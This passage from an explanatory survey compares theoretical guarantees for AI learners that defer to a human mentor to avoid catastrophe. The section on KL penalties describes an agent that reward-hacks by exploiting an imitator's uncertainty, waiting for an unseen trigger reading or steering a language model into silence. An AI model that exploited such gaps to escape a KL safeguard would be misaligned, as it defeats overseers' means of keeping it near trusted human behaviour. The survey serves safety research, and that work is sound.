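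In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues chose a measure of success that concerns nothing except catastrophe. The learner faces T rounds. In each it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action. Its payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened earlier. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T rounds:

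probability of no catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Suppose an assistant has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds. Adding the payoffs gives 999 out of a possible 1,000, but multiplying them gives the plant's chance of surviving every round, which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Another assistant might be safe for 999 rounds and certain to burst the boiler in the remaining one. Its payoffs also add up to 999, but the plant has no chance of surviving.

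Learning theory usually asks only that the average loss per round approach zero. An assistant whose risk per round is 1 in √T meets that standard. Over a million rounds, its risk is one in 1,000 each time, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 10⁴³⁴. To be likely to survive, it has to bring the risk per round down faster than 1/T, so Plaut and colleagues require the total risk to shrink. They define regret as

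R = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

and look for learners whose expected regret approaches zero as T grows.

This regret is almost the quantity P_AI − P_user in the catastrophe version of Kosoy's condition, except that both products use the situations the learner meets. If the assistant steers the plant into a state where anybody would be in danger, the mentor's product falls too, so the regret leaves out part of the harm.

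Regret can also be small because the mentor is bad. Kosoy's principle sets no minimum standard for how safe the mentor must be. Plaut and colleagues think any high-stakes system needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

### Why asking now and then is not enough

Some help from a mentor is not enough, so Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For any two situations x and x′, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of survival by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. If the engineer turned down the burners at 9.0 bar, it is probably safe to turn them down at 9.1.

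Even with this assumption, any learner that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds when the mentor is perfectly safe, and even when the learner knows L and all the situations in advance.

The proof divides a range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help in the next. For example, take a million rounds spread evenly over 10,000 sections, with L equal to 1. A learner that asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It guesses wrong in about half of those, or about 450,000 rounds. Local generalization limits the risk from each wrong action to one in 20,000, and the average risk is one in 40,000. The learner's chance of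 surviving all 450,000 rounds is about one in 77,000.

No single mistake in this example is serious. The learner fails because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern that would let the learner infer the right action in one section from what it saw in another.

### When asking works

Plaut and colleagues then proved a positive result for mentors whose behaviour does have a pattern. The learner must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have finite *VC dimension*, which means there is a limit to how many situations its policies can label in every possible way. One such class is "turn down the burners above a certain pressure", where the learner doesn't know the pressure. The situations also need some randomness, so that an adversary cannot aim every reading at the unknown threshold. If the class meets the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension, an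 adversary can choose every situation.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and proposes actions according to these weights. At random times, it asks the mentor for help and lowers the weights of the policies whose actions differed from the mentor's. Before taking a proposed action, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor again.

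The first idea keeps the number of mistakes low, and the second keeps each mistake cheap, because a wrong action is one that the mentor took in a similar situation. If n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation, and one ignores constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

expected regret ≲ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and expected requests ≲ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

As the number of rounds T grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help approach zero. With one measurement and a million rounds, the added risk is on the order of 1 percent, and the learner asks in about a tenth of the rounds. With ten measurements, also over a million rounds, the added risk is 52 percent and the learner asks in 72 percent of the rounds. Reducing that risk to 1 percent would take about 10⁴² rounds.

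The guarantee has two advantages over Kosoy's condition. First, the learner doesn't need to know exactly what counts as a catastrophe, because it never observes its payoffs and the theorem holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Second, the theorem covers the worst case rather than averaging over a prior, so it holds in every universe that fits the assumptions, however improbable.

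### Reward in a world with irreversible mistakes

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner can also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues answered this question in 2025 for Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. Kosoy's 2019 theorem had covered only finitely many states and hypotheses. In the new result, the learner starts with no knowledge of the environment, but it still knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

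The 2025 paper starts the mentor and the learner in the same state and follows each separately for T rounds. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's. If the mentor would have kept the boiler intact and the learner bursts it in the first round, the learner misses almost all the reward, even if it acts perfectly afterward. This comparison is very close to one with what would happen if the human acted alone.

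The proof shows that avoiding catastrophe, as the 2024 paper defined it, is enough to guarantee high reward. It splits the regret into two parts:

regret = (loss from being in worse states) + (loss from choosing worse actions there)

If r is the bound on added risk in the catastrophe problem, the second part is at most r. To bound the first part, Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure whether the learner's actions lead to the same kinds of states as the mentor's. They can choose these payoffs afterwards because the learner never sees payoffs and its guarantee holds for all of them at once. The learner's states then differ so little from the mentor's that the first part is at most r · T. The total is at most (T + 1) · r, so if r approaches zero, the average loss per round does too.

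This works only for algorithms that avoid catastrophe in general, because an operator can avoid bursting one particular boiler and still run it badly. An algorithm that is nearly as safe as its mentor, for every mentor and all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, must follow the mentor closely enough to earn nearly the same reward.

The limits on regret and on requests both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For one measurement and a million rounds, this is about 32,000, so the learner loses around 3 percent of the possible reward and asks about 3 percent of the time, again ignoring constants. The limit on regret alone would let the learner burst the boiler in the last 32,000 rounds. But the algorithm also satisfies the separate limit on catastrophe, which keeps the probability of this small.

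Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. When each situation is described by many measurements, the limits on regret and requests are barely better than losing or asking in every round. They suggest that starting with recorded data from the mentor could improve these limits a good deal. The learner also needs a perfect way to measure how similar two situations are. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, the measure would have to rate them as very different. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem in machine learning.

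### Staying close to an imitation of the human

Language model developers commonly use a simpler method to keep a system near human behaviour. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can fail when the original model is only an imitation of the people the developers trust.

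The penalty usually depends on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the new policy is acting rather than the old one. The divergence is infinite if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never takes. This makes it a stricter safeguard than many other measures of distance, if the old policy is the human's own.

An imitation of the engineer has to give some probability to any action that the evidence doesn't rule out, even one the engineer would never take. Suppose the engineer would never press the drain key, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. A new policy that matches the imitation, and so presses the key 0.1 percent of the time, has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the engineer. A quantilizer that works from a learned model has the same problem.

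The paper's main theorem describes how an agent could exploit such ignorance. Its imitator considers every policy that a computer could carry out and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis about the engineer can be changed so that she behaves as before until the gauge first shows exactly 11.11 bar, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the gauge has never shown 11.11, her past behaviour fits both versions equally well. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator assigns the changed versions about a millionth of its total probability.

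A reward-seeking agent can wait for that reading and then follow the changed version. Its divergence from the imitation is at most 20 bits, or about 14 *nats*, the natural-logarithm unit the paper uses. The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it acts afterwards and however safe the engineer's own behaviour was. If the reward function leaves out something important, the highest-reward policy may be disastrous.

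The construction resembles the twin world-model of 2020 but has the opposite effect. A hypothesis that the data cannot refute makes Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent more careful, because that agent plans for the worst. An ordinary imitator averages over its hypotheses, so such a hypothesis leads it to assign a small probability to behaviour the human would never show, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that probability.

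More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent earned a higher reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They limited the agent's total divergence from the unmodified model to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

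The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The first empty replies were unlikely under the original model and used up much of the budget. Once the transcript contained several of them, the original model also predicted more, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, and the agent was less successful at keeping the student silent.

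Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat agent's about 85 percent of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, even though the average divergence per token fell. They conclude that developers should count total divergence over a whole conversation.

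A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a pattern that has about a one in 22,000 chance under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

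This argument rests on plausibility, because nobody measured the divergence from real human conversations. The experiment also used only a few trained agents, and a rude silence is far less harmful than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current systems were too weak to show the exact failure their theorem describes. Silence was a simple behaviour, but its simplicity did not come from maximising reward, so the experiment did not test that step of the argument. It did show an agent using a modest budget to push an imitation into a simple pattern and keep it there.

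To address this, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator of the 2021 paper. As long as that imitator keeps the mentor's true policy among its candidates, it never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the mentor. Sometimes the agent has no acceptable action and has to ask for help. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently for large language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several models and comparing their predictions, but they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

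Even closeness to the real mentor gives a weaker guarantee than Kosoy's when the budget is this large. A policy within 10 nats of the engineer could raise the probability of an event from one in a million to about 76 percent. Guaranteeing an added risk of at most 0.1 percentage points for every event would require a budget of about two millionths of a nat for the whole task. Like the 2021 theorem, this guarantee firmly protects only against things the engineer would never do.

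### Several mentors, or none

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends this line of work to an agent with several mentors. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its estimate of the best value it can achieve falls to −1 or lower. It also explores by letting a mentor act for long stretches, because a mentor's policy may take a while to produce good results. The agent does at least about as well as the best mentor to which it gives a reasonable prior probability, starting from all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps (the exact exponent is slightly larger). For a million steps, this means roughly 10,000 exceptions, ignoring constants. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that their agent eventually catches up with its mentor. Here too, though, the comparison starts from the position the agent has already reached.

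A capable mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain in unfamiliar situations but cannot ask for help. The learner starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the learner's average regret approaches zero. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no learner can achieve this, because there is no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial. The regret bound also worsens exponentially as the number of measurements grows.

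Abstaining replaces the human baseline with doing nothing, which is no help when the boiler's water level is falling.

### How the guarantees compare with Kosoy's condition

Kosoy's condition needs a prior over the user's values, while most of these theorems do not. The imitator's guarantee applies to every event, and Plaut and colleagues' guarantees apply to every payoff function that fits their assumptions. The drawback is that these learners aim only to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better than its mentor because it receives a reward signal, but somebody has to make sure that the signal reflects what the user wants.

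Timing also differs. Plaut and colleagues fix the number of rounds, T, in advance and tune the algorithm to it. Their catastrophe bound also holds at every earlier round, because it multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest loss each can cause, and neither is larger in earlier rounds. The 2025 reward bound is proportionally weaker early in the task.

| Guarantee | Whose values count | Every moment covered? | Per universe or on average? | May the learner surpass the mentor? |
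|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic condition | The user's, as far as the prior includes them | Yes | Average shortfall over the prior | Yes |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | Safety: nobody's. Performance: the reward signal | Safety: yes. Performance: only in the limit | True universe, more weakly if its prior probability is low | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2021 | Nobody's; any event counts | Yes, but more weakly over time | True mentor policy, more weakly if its prior probability is low | No, it only imitates |
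| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Any definition of catastrophe that fits local generalization | Yes, up to a fixed horizon | Every universe that fits the assumptions | Not by design |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Any reward function, though the learner never sees it | Mainly at the horizon | Every universe that fits the assumptions | Not by design |
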